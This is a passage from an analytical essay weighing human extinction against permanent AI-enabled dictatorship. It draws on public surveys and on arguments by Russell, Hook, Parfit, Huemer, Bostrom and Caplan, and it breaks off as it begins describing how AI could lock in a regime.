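In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asked people on social media whether they would prefer that everyone wait an extra ten years for advanced AI or that a single group monopolise it with a ten-year head start. He ran nine polls across three platforms, with a company, a government or a multinational body as the monopolist. A majority chose delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. Clark (2023) called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal" in *Import AI 351*, a newsletter on AI research.

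Buterin's polls are unscientific because the followers of one account are not a sample of the public, and those who vote may not be typical followers. His audience probably includes many cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who tend to distrust central control and so would dislike a monopoly. But many of them presumably also like new technology, which should make a delay less attractive. Buterin has similarly mixed views, and Fortune (2023) described the essay that reported the polls as enthusiastic about technology in general but more cautious about AI. We therefore can't tell how far the public's answers would differ from these, or in which direction.

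Buterin acknowledged that each poll was small, but thought the uniform results made up for it. Uniform results make a fluke less likely, but they don't correct a bias that all nine polls share. Suppose 70% of Buterin's followers prefer delay, but only 45% of the public does. With 100 voters in each poll, delay would almost certainly win all nine, and further polls of the same followers would be just as misleading about the public.

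It is also unclear how people who vote for delay rank the disasters. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship has reason to reject a monopoly. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a hundred times worse than dictatorship may vote the same way, because ten more years would give researchers time to make AI safe. The main drawback of delay in the poll is ten years without the benefits of advanced AI. To separate the two groups, a question would have to offer a monopoly that makes AI takeover less likely than the alternative does. The polls also assumed that everyone would respect the delay. In practice somebody would have to enforce it, and a body strong enough to do that worldwide might worry the same voters.

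Buterin concluded that people do not trust any particular institution with so much power. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Buterin added that many people might accept their own government taking over the world, but not a major government picked at random. Wiblin worried most about rogue AI, with AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind, and was inclined to think that more central control might be an acceptable tradeoff. Wiblin traced this trust in authority to growing up in Australia, and Buterin, in reply, mentioned coming from Russia. Two voters who read "a government" in a poll may therefore picture very different rulers and give opposite answers, even if they agree about how bad a cruel dictatorship would be.

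### Extinction compared with a disaster that leaves survivors

The best evidence on how ordinary people compare disasters comes from Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked people to rank three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
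- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

More than 80% of participants in both the British and the American public samples ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. Counting only deaths, the first difference is four times as large as the second, but humanity's future ends only in C. Schubert and colleagues say a person finds extinction "uniquely bad" if they think the second difference is greater.

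Most people did not find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers also gave other participants altered versions of the outcomes. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that survivors could recover and have a long future, while extinction would leave no future. The last described a utopia without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless everyone died. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among participants who had ranked A best and C worst.

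| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the victims and forget about the future. That fits the higher figures for zebras and infertility, which involve less direct harm to people, although the infertility result in the American sample could be chance. The reminder also more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries. The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, but counting those people does not change the pattern. Among all British participants, the share rises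 from 19% in the plain version to 39% with the reminder and 67% with the utopia.

Some participants may have considered the future but been pessimistic about the survivors' prospects. The plain version does not specify whether civilisation recovers after 80% of people die. Anyone who expects no recovery will think that B already destroys most of the future and that C adds less to the loss. The utopia version specifies a full recovery, and it adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Because the two versions differ in several ways, we can't attribute the whole jump to 77% to the quality of the future.

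Still, the quality of the future probably matters to people. In a separate American survey of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues found that participants who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. If people think extinction is terrible because of what it prevents, they should think it less terrible when the alternative is survival under a permanent dictatorship. Nobody has tested this with these vignettes, since none describes a bleak future. Researchers could easily add a version in which humanity recovers under a ruler whom no one can ever remove.

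People may also value humanity's continued existence for its own sake. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. Someone with this preference would see some value even in a world of unhappy subjects, because the species would survive. This is in tension with the utopia result, and the two studies don't show which consideration would matter more to people choosing between extinction and lasting tyranny.

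Many philosophers who think extinction is uniquely bad also rely on the view that creating new happy people makes the world better. The public does not clearly share this view. The American participants rated it 4.45 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint of 4.

### Bad, but not the top priority

For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which looked at how much effort people think preventing extinction deserves, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In both countries, 66% to 70% said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and most of the others said neither. An earlier study by Schubert and colleagues found that 78% called extinction bad, perhaps because it offered only "bad" and "not bad" as answers, with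 no middle option.

The wording made an even larger difference in questions about priorities. Asked about extinction on its own, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

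Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%. This gap might suggest that people would change their priorities if they thought harder about the stakes, so the researchers tried two ways of getting them to.

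In the first experiment, some participants began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This roughly halved the median probability of human extinction that they required, from 20% to 9.5%. But when they had to split limited resources between preventing extinction and issues like healthcare, they did not give extinction significantly higher priority than other participants did. In the second experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those without the training.

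These results count against a hopeful reading of the 2019 experiments. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggested that reflection might lead more people to that view. Even if it did, what people want governments to do might not change. They may feel a stronger duty to people who are suffering now, a possibility that Coleman and colleagues did not examine closely. The list of issues also did not include permanent dictatorship or any other global catastrophe, so a low rank for extinction does not mean that people would give up survival to protect freedom.

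### American leadership and shared control

Some people would accept more danger from AI to stop a rival state from getting ahead. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reports a survey relevant to this choice. RAND, the American research organisation where all three work, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

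When respondents rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 72% answered 6 or higher out of 10, and 37% answered 10. When they rated their concern about China being the leader, 72% answered 6 or higher and 38% answered 10. Support was higher for having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems, with 78% answering 6 or higher and 48% answering 10.

Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The US government and private firms each had moderate support.

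Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some respondents may have meant to reject everyone on the list, which would fit Buterin's suspicion that people trust nobody with this much power. A follow-up question about why they chose it would have helped separate these respondents from those with no opinion.

People who more strongly favored American leadership were also more open to shared control. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each attitude affected the odds of choosing an arrangement over "none of the above", holding age, income, sex and the other attitudes constant. By their estimates, a person who rated American leadership at 10 had a little over twice the odds of choosing a multinational partnership as a similar person who rated it at 5, and about three times the odds of choosing the US government. Worry about China made people more likely to choose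 the US government or private firms, but had no clear effect on support for either kind of partnership.

Wanting America to lead is compatible with wanting several countries to run the most powerful systems. "A multinational partnership" doesn't specify its members, so one respondent may picture the United States and its allies while another includes China. Respondents could also give both American leadership and safety monitoring a 10, because they didn't have to give anything up for either. A question about the race itself would have to include a tradeoff, such as whether the United States should slow down to make AI safer if this gave China an even chance of taking the lead. Buterin's polls don't measure this either, because the delay they offered applied to everyone. A person could vote for a worldwide delay and still want the United States to race if China refused to stop.

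### How far these answers differ from researchers'

The last column of the table from Schubert and colleagues' experiments shows the clearest difference. Asked the same plain question as the public, 86% of people who put existential risk first found extinction uniquely bad, compared with about one in five members of the public. This gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the group. They recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to reducing existential risk, and kept only people who named this as their most important cause. Only 28 of them answered the plain version's second question. The result applies to committed opponents of extinction, who need not be researchers, and AI researchers in general may be closer to the public.

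The public's and AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk measure different things, even where both are 5%. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median American gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause within a century. AI Impacts got 5% from AI researchers on its broadest question, which covered extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, with no deadline.

The figures for concern about authoritarian power are also misleadingly similar. In RAND's survey, 72% worried about Chinese leadership, and in AI Impacts' survey, 73% were seriously concerned about authoritarian rulers. But an American may dislike Chinese leadership because of jobs, military strength or national pride, without thinking about dictatorship. A researcher worried about authoritarian rulers may have had several governments in mind, including their own.

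## The case for putting survival first

Philosophers offer three main arguments for putting survival first. The first is that people who survive a disaster can recover from it. The second is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. The third is that technology may become so dangerous that humanity cannot survive without giving up much of its freedom. Each argument can support ranking extinction as worse than a bad future that humanity survives, such as a harsh dictatorship, but they need different premises, so someone can reject one and keep the others.

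### The chance of recovery

The simplest argument runs as follows:

1. If humanity dies out, no later generation can put anything right.
2. If people survive under a bad regime, a later generation may reform or overthrow it.
3. A future that may still turn out well is better than no future at all.
4. Therefore, survival under a bad regime is better than extinction.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, applied this reasoning to the Cold War. He argued that even if communism was as bad as its worst enemies said, later generations could improve it, because past tyrannies had all eventually been reformed or ended. "While men continue to exist, improvement is possible," he wrote. He made the same argument to communists who would rather see humanity die than let the other side win.

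The third premise is false for some regimes, because the word "may" allows for chances of improvement that are too small to make up for how bad the regime is. In Greaves's dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch, the probability of improvement is only about 1%. On the scale used earlier for that case, with a free future at 100 and extinction at 0, survival still beats extinction if life under the regime has any positive value. But if life there is so bad that the future under the regime is worth −5, survival is worth 0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × 100, or about −4, which is worse than extinction. The chance of escape would have to rise to about 5% for survival to be better.

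Russell's historical claim has held up well for the regime he had in mind, the Soviet Union, which collapsed thirty years after he wrote. But it had foreign rivals and leaders who grew old and died, and Caplan's account of lasting totalitarianism depends on a world state with no rivals and with leaders who don't age and die.

### Russell and Hook on communism and the bomb

Russell had defended this ranking in public before. In the late 1950s he wanted both sides to give up nuclear weapons under international control. If the Soviet Union refused, he said, he would rather the West disarmed alone, even if that led to communist rule, than risk the end of humanity. The American philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist turned fierce anti-communist, attacked this view in "A Foreign Policy for Survival", published in *The New Leader* in April 1958. The exchange ran until July, when the magazine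 published Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats" in the same issue. Russell returned to the subject in his 1961 book, and Hook (1962) did so in a symposium in *Partisan Review*.

In the book, Russell begins with Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death. He approves of Henry's choice because Henry's death might have helped to free other people, but he thinks a nuclear war could free nobody. It might kill everyone, leave bands of plunderers in a world without social order, or at best produce strict despotisms that rationed every necessity. Even Herman Kahn, an American strategist who thought nuclear war justified in some circumstances, expected it to lead to "disaster socialism". Russell concludes that anyone who fights such a war for liberty will lose that liberty too.

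This point doesn't depend on how bad communism is. A person who values freedom far above life should still refuse a war that destroys both. The argument applies only once war has come, though, and Hook was mainly interested in what a threat of war could prevent.

Russell also argues from the rights of people outside the conflict. Most inhabitants of India and Africa wished only to be left alone, and he asks what right Western anti-communists had to inflict death on them. *Quick and the Dead*, from the American magazine *Worldview*, makes a related claim that a man may choose his own death only for the sake of life for others, and cannot take part in the suicide of the human race. The argument about neutral countries counts against anyone who would gamble with other people's lives. It also raises a problem for Russell, because a worldwide communist regime would rule those countries without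 their consent too. He must also claim that killing people wrongs them much more than subjecting them does, which is plausible if the subjection ends but less obvious if it never will.

The *Worldview* piece goes further and claims that having no world could never be better than having one. Few people would accept this without exceptions. Soares and Bensinger's scale has two categories for futures worse than an empty universe, and anyone who thinks such a future is possible must accept that an empty world could be better.

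Some people did hold the opposite ranking. Bertrand Russell writes in his autobiography, as quoted on the website *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, that he was horrified to hear Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady, say she would prefer the destruction of the human race to its succumbing to communism.

Hook's view is harder to classify. He denied that staying alive was enough, and Miller's *Sidney Hook*, an essay on his career, includes the line that a worthy life has more to it than survival. He thought the West was defending people's freedom to choose their own way of life and to say no to tyranny. He asked why the war against Hitler was just but resistance to communism was wicked, when Soviet camps were hardly better than Nazi ones. But most of his case would hold even if extinction were much worse than communist rule, because he rejected the terms of the choice.

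Hook called it "patently absurd" to think that the West's only choices were nuclear war and surrender. The West was doing neither at the time, and he thought the balance of terror could last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He was convinced that no nuclear war would come if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons, a view he said he had defended at length in his debates with Russell. He thought it criminal folly to announce in advance that the West would disarm alone, whatever the Soviet Union did. The Soviet government, he argued, would have no reason to accept controls if it could get everything it wanted by refusing them.

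Suppose, with invented numbers, that being ready to fight brings a 2% chance of a war that kills everyone and otherwise leaves the West free. Disarming unilaterally removes that risk but brings an 80% chance of communist rule. Being ready to fight is then the better policy unless extinction is more than 40 times as bad as communist rule. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad agrees with Russell that it is the worse outcome, but should still choose Hook's policy.

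*Liberty or Death*, a *Worldview* editorial, makes a similar complaint about the diplomat George Kennan's argument that nothing could justify risking the destruction of humanity. The editorial grants that the conclusion follows from Kennan's terms, but objects that they are the kind of absolute, either-or terms he rejects when writing about foreign aid or the United Nations.

Hook also doubted that surrender would ensure survival. He warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". His fear was reasonable, since communist states might still go to war with each other. In 1969 the Soviet Union and China, both nuclear-armed, fought on their border.

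The Cold War ended without a nuclear war or a Western surrender, as Hook had said it could. That is only modest evidence that he judged the risk correctly. The Cuban missile crisis came within a year of his article, and even a policy with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would usually have turned out well. The end of the Cold War did not test Russell's view either, because the Soviet regime fell in a world where freer countries still existed.

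In reply to Russell's hope that tyrannies end, Hook wrote that the resistance movements against Hitler depended on countries that were still free or still hostile to Germany. A communist world would have no such countries. Hook added that communist dictatorships set up false underground movements to destroy real ones. And a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its rebels or die. The reasoning that had led the West to disarm would then imply that everyone should obey, since nobody could survive refusing. This point about a weapons monopoly also applies to an AI-enabled dictatorship if its weapons are as far superior to everyone else's.

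In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell imagines pleading for the human race before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead. He admits that he cannot say human life has been happy, because most people since the invention of agriculture have lived with hardship and too much work. He asks for a reprieve because of what people might still achieve in knowledge, art and love. If this potential is his reason for saving humanity, a regime that permanently prevented such achievements would remove the reason. This is the central weakness in his position, since his ranking holds only if the tyranny will some day end, or if life under it has some value that his plea leaves out.

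### Jaspers and a world with no outside

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers saw the difficulty earlier. He had lived through Nazi rule and knew that foreign armies had ended it. In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt*, reprinted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he considers what would happen if a dictatorship conquered the English-speaking countries from within. No outside power would be left to free them, and the despotism would have all of modern technology at its disposal. Jaspers still believed that "man cannot be forever enslaved", but called this a very distant comfort. He likened it to Plato's remark that everything possible will happen somewhere in the course of infinite time.

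Russell and Jaspers agreed that tyranny ends, but Jaspers asked how long people would have to wait. A regime that falls after 40 years leaves most of its subjects' grandchildren free, but if it lasts 40,000 years, its eventual fall is no comfort to the people living under it.

In the 1950s, Jaspers argued that nuclear war might soon end humanity, as Andren recounts in an article on Jaspers's idea of world responsibility. His 1958 book on the subject, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, sets this danger beside totalitarian rule, which could destroy what makes life worth living. Jaspers would not rank one above the other. He did not think clever policy could remove the nuclear danger, and appealed instead for a change of heart in every human being.

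Jaspers's refusal to rank the two losses can seem evasive, because a government that must choose between them implies a trade-off ratio by its choice, even if officials decline to state one. But the refusal has some merit, since the losses differ in kind and a person may honestly have no fixed rate for exchanging one for the other. People who decide in advance which disaster they would accept may also stop looking for ways to avoid both. Hook made much the same complaint about Russell, although it led Hook to support nuclear deterrence and Jaspers to call for moral reform.

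### Parfit's comparison

Russell and Hook were arguing about people then alive and their near descendants. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, since that is where nearly all the deaths are. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater. This is the comparison that Schubert and colleagues adapted for their experiments. We can set out Parfit's reasoning in four steps:

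1. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another billion years, so most of human history may still lie ahead.
2. It would be a great loss if that history never happened.
3. After a war that killed 99%, the survivors could rebuild and have that history. After a war that killed everyone, it could never happen.
4. Therefore, the step from 99% to 100% is far worse than the step from peace to 99%.

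Parfit gave two reasons for the second step. A utilitarian will regret all the happiness that never exists. Someone who cares more about human achievement will regret the loss of science, art and progress towards a just world, all of which Parfit thought had barely begun. The second reason matters because the many people who doubt that adding happy people makes the world better can still think it would be a disaster if science or moral progress stopped for ever.

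Suppose 8 billion people are alive and 100 trillion more would live if humanity lasted. The 99% war kills 7.92 billion people. Killing the last 1% adds only 80 million deaths but also prevents 100 trillion future lives. If all the steps in the argument hold, the loss from killing the last 1% is over 12,000 times as large as the loss from killing the first 99%, counting both deaths and prevented lives.

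That result assumes that the survivors recover. If they have only a 30% chance of recovering, the 99% war destroys 70 trillion of the expected future lives and killing the survivors destroys the remaining 30 trillion, so the step from peace to the 99% war is the larger loss. On these figures, Parfit's conclusion holds only if the chance of recovery is above about one half. Anyone who thinks a ruined world would probably stay ruined should think the two wars are much closer in badness.

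Parfit's comparison does not mention tyranny. Its few survivors are free to rebuild whatever kind of society they like. Anyone who uses it to argue for accepting a dictatorship must also assume that the subjects would go on to have a long and valuable future. Applying it to AI requires the same assumption about the survivors. The comparison fits well with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that preventing extinction by AI is worth some risk of nuclear war, because a nuclear war would probably leave people who could recover. It fits a permanent world dictatorship less well because, although far more people would survive, they might never be able to recover.

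### Huemer's arithmetic

The American philosopher Michael Huemer is a libertarian, which makes him an unlikely defender of an intrusive state. In a blog post, Huemer (2020), *The Case for Tyranny*, he sets out the one argument against liberty that he found hard to answer. He starts with the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years with an average population of 8 billion, and an average life lasts 80 years, the number of future lives is

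*8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100,000,000,000,000*

or 100 trillion. Now suppose that some decision adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. People laugh at risks that small. But one-millionth of 100 trillion is 100 million, so the decision costs 100 million lives in expectation.

A hundred million lives of 80 years each add up to 8 billion years, or one year for every person now alive. If the arithmetic is right, a policy that removed this tiny risk would be worth adopting even if it shortened everyone's life by almost a year. Almost any temporary restriction on freedom would do less harm than that, so it too would be justified if it removed the risk.

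A permanent restriction is different, because the 100 trillion future people would live under it too. Spread over all of them, the benefit of 100 million lives is one-millionth of a life each, or about 42 minutes out of 80 years. If permanent surveillance made each life worse by more than the loss of 42 minutes, it would do more harm than the extinction risk it removed. The number of future people makes preventing extinction look overwhelmingly important only when the harm done to prevent it falls on the present generation. If that harm is also permanent, it grows in proportion to the number of future people, so the number cancels out of the comparison.

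### Why free people might destroy themselves

Huemer's argument for surveillance has its own premises:

1. As technology advances, people can do more with it at a lower cost in money, time and skill.
2. Almost any technology that can do great good can also do great harm.
3. So, if technology keeps advancing, a single person will one day be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.
4. Among billions of people, at least one will want to.
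5. Banning the dangerous technologies and building defences against them will not reliably prevent it.
6. Therefore, humanity may be able to survive only if somebody watches everyone closely enough to step in.

Huemer's example is a cheap genetic engineering device that an untrained person could use to design a charming kitten, or a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and is as deadly as AIDS. He admits that he does not know which technology will bring the danger, but he claims that the trend is toward individuals being able to kill far more people. Until now, a lone criminal could kill thousands at most, and anyone who wanted to kill more needed a government.

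The fourth premise requires only a very small number of bad people. If each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of trying to destroy humanity, the world would see about eight attempts a year. For humanity to have even odds of lasting Huemer's million years, each person's yearly chance of destroying it would have to fall to roughly one in ten quadrillion. Making murder and suicide rare is not enough if each person can kill everyone, which is why Huemer was unmoved when readers suggested better education or the genetic improvement of human character. He replied that culture and evolution already discourage both, yet both still happen.

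But surveillance would have to meet the same standard. With eight attempts a year, a system that stopped all but one in a million would still let one through about every 125,000 years, far short of the million years it is meant to protect. The people running it would also have to stay honest. One reader recalled that relatives who travelled in the Soviet bloc had seen almost no violent crime, but a huge amount of bribery and theft of state property. Heavy policing can suppress street crime and still let a determined person with money bribe their way through.

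The fifth premise is the most open to dispute. Huemer accepts that tight control of particular technologies has worked so far, because very few of them could kill millions. He expects dangerous technologies to multiply until nobody can foresee them all. He also thinks that defence usually costs more than attack, citing missile defence in the Cold War. The American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built defences, the United States would build more missiles, since that was cheaper than shooting them down. The example applies less well to disease, where a cheap vaccine or better protective equipment could blunt an attack without surveillance. But an attacker needs to release a virus only once, while these protections have to reach nearly everyone in time.

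Another reader suggested that humanity might spread to other planets before anyone could destroy it. Huemer agreed that a civilisation on many planets would be very hard to destroy, but thought people were much closer to building world-destroying weapons than permanent settlements elsewhere. If he is right, there will be a dangerous period when the weapons exist but the settlements don't. Surveillance might then be necessary only until the settlements or the defences were ready, which would make it far less objectionable.

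Huemer limits his conclusion more than his title suggests. He says he chose the title to attract readers, and that no interesting argument supports concentration camps, a ban on criticising the government or the abolition of private property. He calls political freedom an almost unmitigated good up to now, and says his figures for the future are guesses. The monitoring he has in mind would apply above all to government officials. When a reader objected that the state has been the most effective means of destroying whole peoples, he agreed and said humanity needed a solution to both that danger and the danger from individuals. He listed targeted restrictions, defensive technology and the end of privacy as possible answers, and invited readers to suggest a fourth.

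### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom had developed a similar argument at greater length in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (good inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have made them at home by heating sand.

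He hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require every state to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

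Bostrom thinks that a general defence against a black ball that individuals could use would require real-time worldwide surveillance, which might need to be in place before the invention. He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI systems sort the recordings and alert human officers when something looks suspicious. Other black balls would need different remedies. If a new weapon rewarded whichever country struck first, the world would need a way to restrain governments, because watching private citizens would not help.

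Bostrom argues that the possibility of black balls gives humanity a reason to want surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to how probable the hypothesis is. He weighs it against the danger that such powers would serve a tyrant or make a bad regime permanent. He does not assert that the hypothesis is true or recommend the panopticon all things considered. Readers have often missed these qualifications, partly because the panopticon is so vivid.

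Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so a disaster that 85% of people survive would qualify. On Parfit's view, such a disaster is a much smaller loss than extinction, because the survivors would probably recover. A person could accept Bostrom's hypothesis and use the same reasoning to reject permanent surveillance, since humanity could recover from a terrible pandemic but might never recover from a perfect police state. Only Huemer's version, in which one person can kill everyone, forces a choice between risking extinction and giving up liberty.

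Even if this argument holds, it does not favour every strong government. A regime that watches everyone has no particular reason to use its power against pandemics or dangerous weapons if it can protect itself in other ways, and it might build such weapons for its own purposes. Anyone who accepts the argument should want monitoring that prevents mass killing, constrains the people who run it and ends when the danger does, and a personal dictatorship does not inherently provide any of these.

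### An exit, or a life worth living

These arguments depend on how long the bad regime lasts and what life is like under it. Huemer's figures let us combine the two. Suppose humanity would otherwise have a million good years, with the same number of people alive at all times, and that freedom returns in full when the regime falls. Let *T* be the number of years the regime lasts and *w* the value of a life under it, where 1 means as good as a free life, 0 means no better or worse than never having existed, and −1 means as bad as a free life is good. Then

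*share of the future's value lost = (1 − w) × T ÷ 1,000,000*

Immediate extinction loses 100%.

| How long the regime lasts | Life is half as good as a free life | Life is worth nothing | Life is as bad as a free life is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 years | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All 1,000,000 years | 50% | 100% | 200% |

If the regime will fall within a thousand years, extinction is at least 500 times worse in every column. A person who accepted these assumptions would accept a 50-percentage-point increase in the chance of a miserable thousand-year dictatorship to remove little more than a tenth of a point of extinction risk. These assumptions make Russell's ranking easy to defend, even for a regime as bad as he feared.

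If the regime lasts as long as humanity does, the comparison depends entirely on the quality of life under it, shown in the table's columns. Extinction is still twice as bad as the regime if life is half as good as it would have been in freedom, equally bad if life is worth nothing, and only half as bad if life is miserable. People who reject this way of adding up lives may fill in the table differently, for instance because they value humanity's continued existence for its own sake.

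In practice nobody would know in advance how long a regime would last, and even a modest chance that it is permanent would account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a miserable regime has a 10% chance of lasting for ever and otherwise falls within a thousand years. The expected loss is about 20%, nearly all of it from the 10% chance. Extinction is then five times as bad as the regime, compared with 500 times as bad if the regime were certain to fall within a thousand years. If the chance of permanence rises above one half, the regime becomes worse than extinction. Survival can therefore come first if people will probably escape the regime, or if their lives under it will be worth living even though they can't escape.

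## The case that a permanent loss of freedom is as bad as extinction

People have different reasons for considering a permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction, or worse. Such a regime might waste almost all the good that the future could hold, even if its subjects lived tolerably. Life under it might be worse than no life at all. Or it might be a grave wrong for anyone to hold power that nobody can resist, even if the ruler is kind. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the others.

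Waste and misery both grow with time, so it matters a great deal whether any dictatorship could last.

### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that the main ones did not last long. He asks whether they were bound to fall or could have survived with better luck.

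Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks a more cautious Hitler would have ruled until he died. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their regimes softened because of their successors. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Mikhail Gorbachev later began moderate reforms that he could not control, and the Soviet Union broke up. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives soon after Mao's death.

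Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came when conditions were better, so poor performance does not by itself explain why these systems ended. In Caplan's view, they ended because new leaders did not want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Senior officials were especially likely to have seen for themselves how much richer and happier people were in freer countries.

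A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by shutting out the world, as North Korea has done. But it then stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can remove it at little risk. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A handful of totalitarian states could also last, as in George Orwell's *1984*, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies.

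History therefore supports the expectation that tyrannies will soften, but only for regimes with freer neighbours. There are also very few cases, and Caplan counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one. Tyrannies that soften don't always become free. After Mao, China changed from a totalitarian state to an authoritarian one, and authoritarian governments have historically been quite durable.

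### Caplan's estimate

New technology could help a regime manage succession. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of ordinary people would make much difference, because past regimes could already keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to those regimes came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify them, and drugs or genetic engineering might produce people who never have doubts. Caplan also thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in peak health.

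Caplan then estimates the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what Caplan knew at the time | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
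| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries matters far more than the technology. If the only possible outcomes were today's number of countries or a single world state, the overall figure of 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single state. For someone who thinks political unification is much less likely than that, the overall figure would be correspondingly lower.

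80,000 Hours gives a lower estimate because it argues that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be permanent. But Caplan's estimate only requires a regime to last at least a thousand years, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. How long a regime lasts matters for ranking the outcomes because, on Huemer's figures, even a miserable regime that fell after a thousand years would destroy only a tiny share of the future's value.

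Caplan's figure also gives little weight to the danger that most worries people who study AI, because he expected any world government to begin democratically, probably through the gradual merging of regional unions. Bostrom had suggested that one country could instead use a breakthrough in AI or another technology to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent the leader from keeping its monopoly for long enough. Anyone who expects AI to give its first owner a large and lasting lead has reason to put the risk higher than Caplan did.

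Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom might lead to a world government that later turns totalitarian, because totalitarian movements grow when many people believe that only great sacrifices can remove a grave danger. He accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But a totalitarian state may also be bad at preventing other disasters, because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Accepting a dictatorship to prevent extinction may therefore fail to prevent it.

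### How AI could make lock-in last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in*, describe how a regime could use AI to preserve its founding goals indefinitely. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with the researcher Fin Moorhouse, summarises their argument. Suppose a state, company or alliance already dominates the world militarily and wants to fix a constitution for ever. It could then take four steps:

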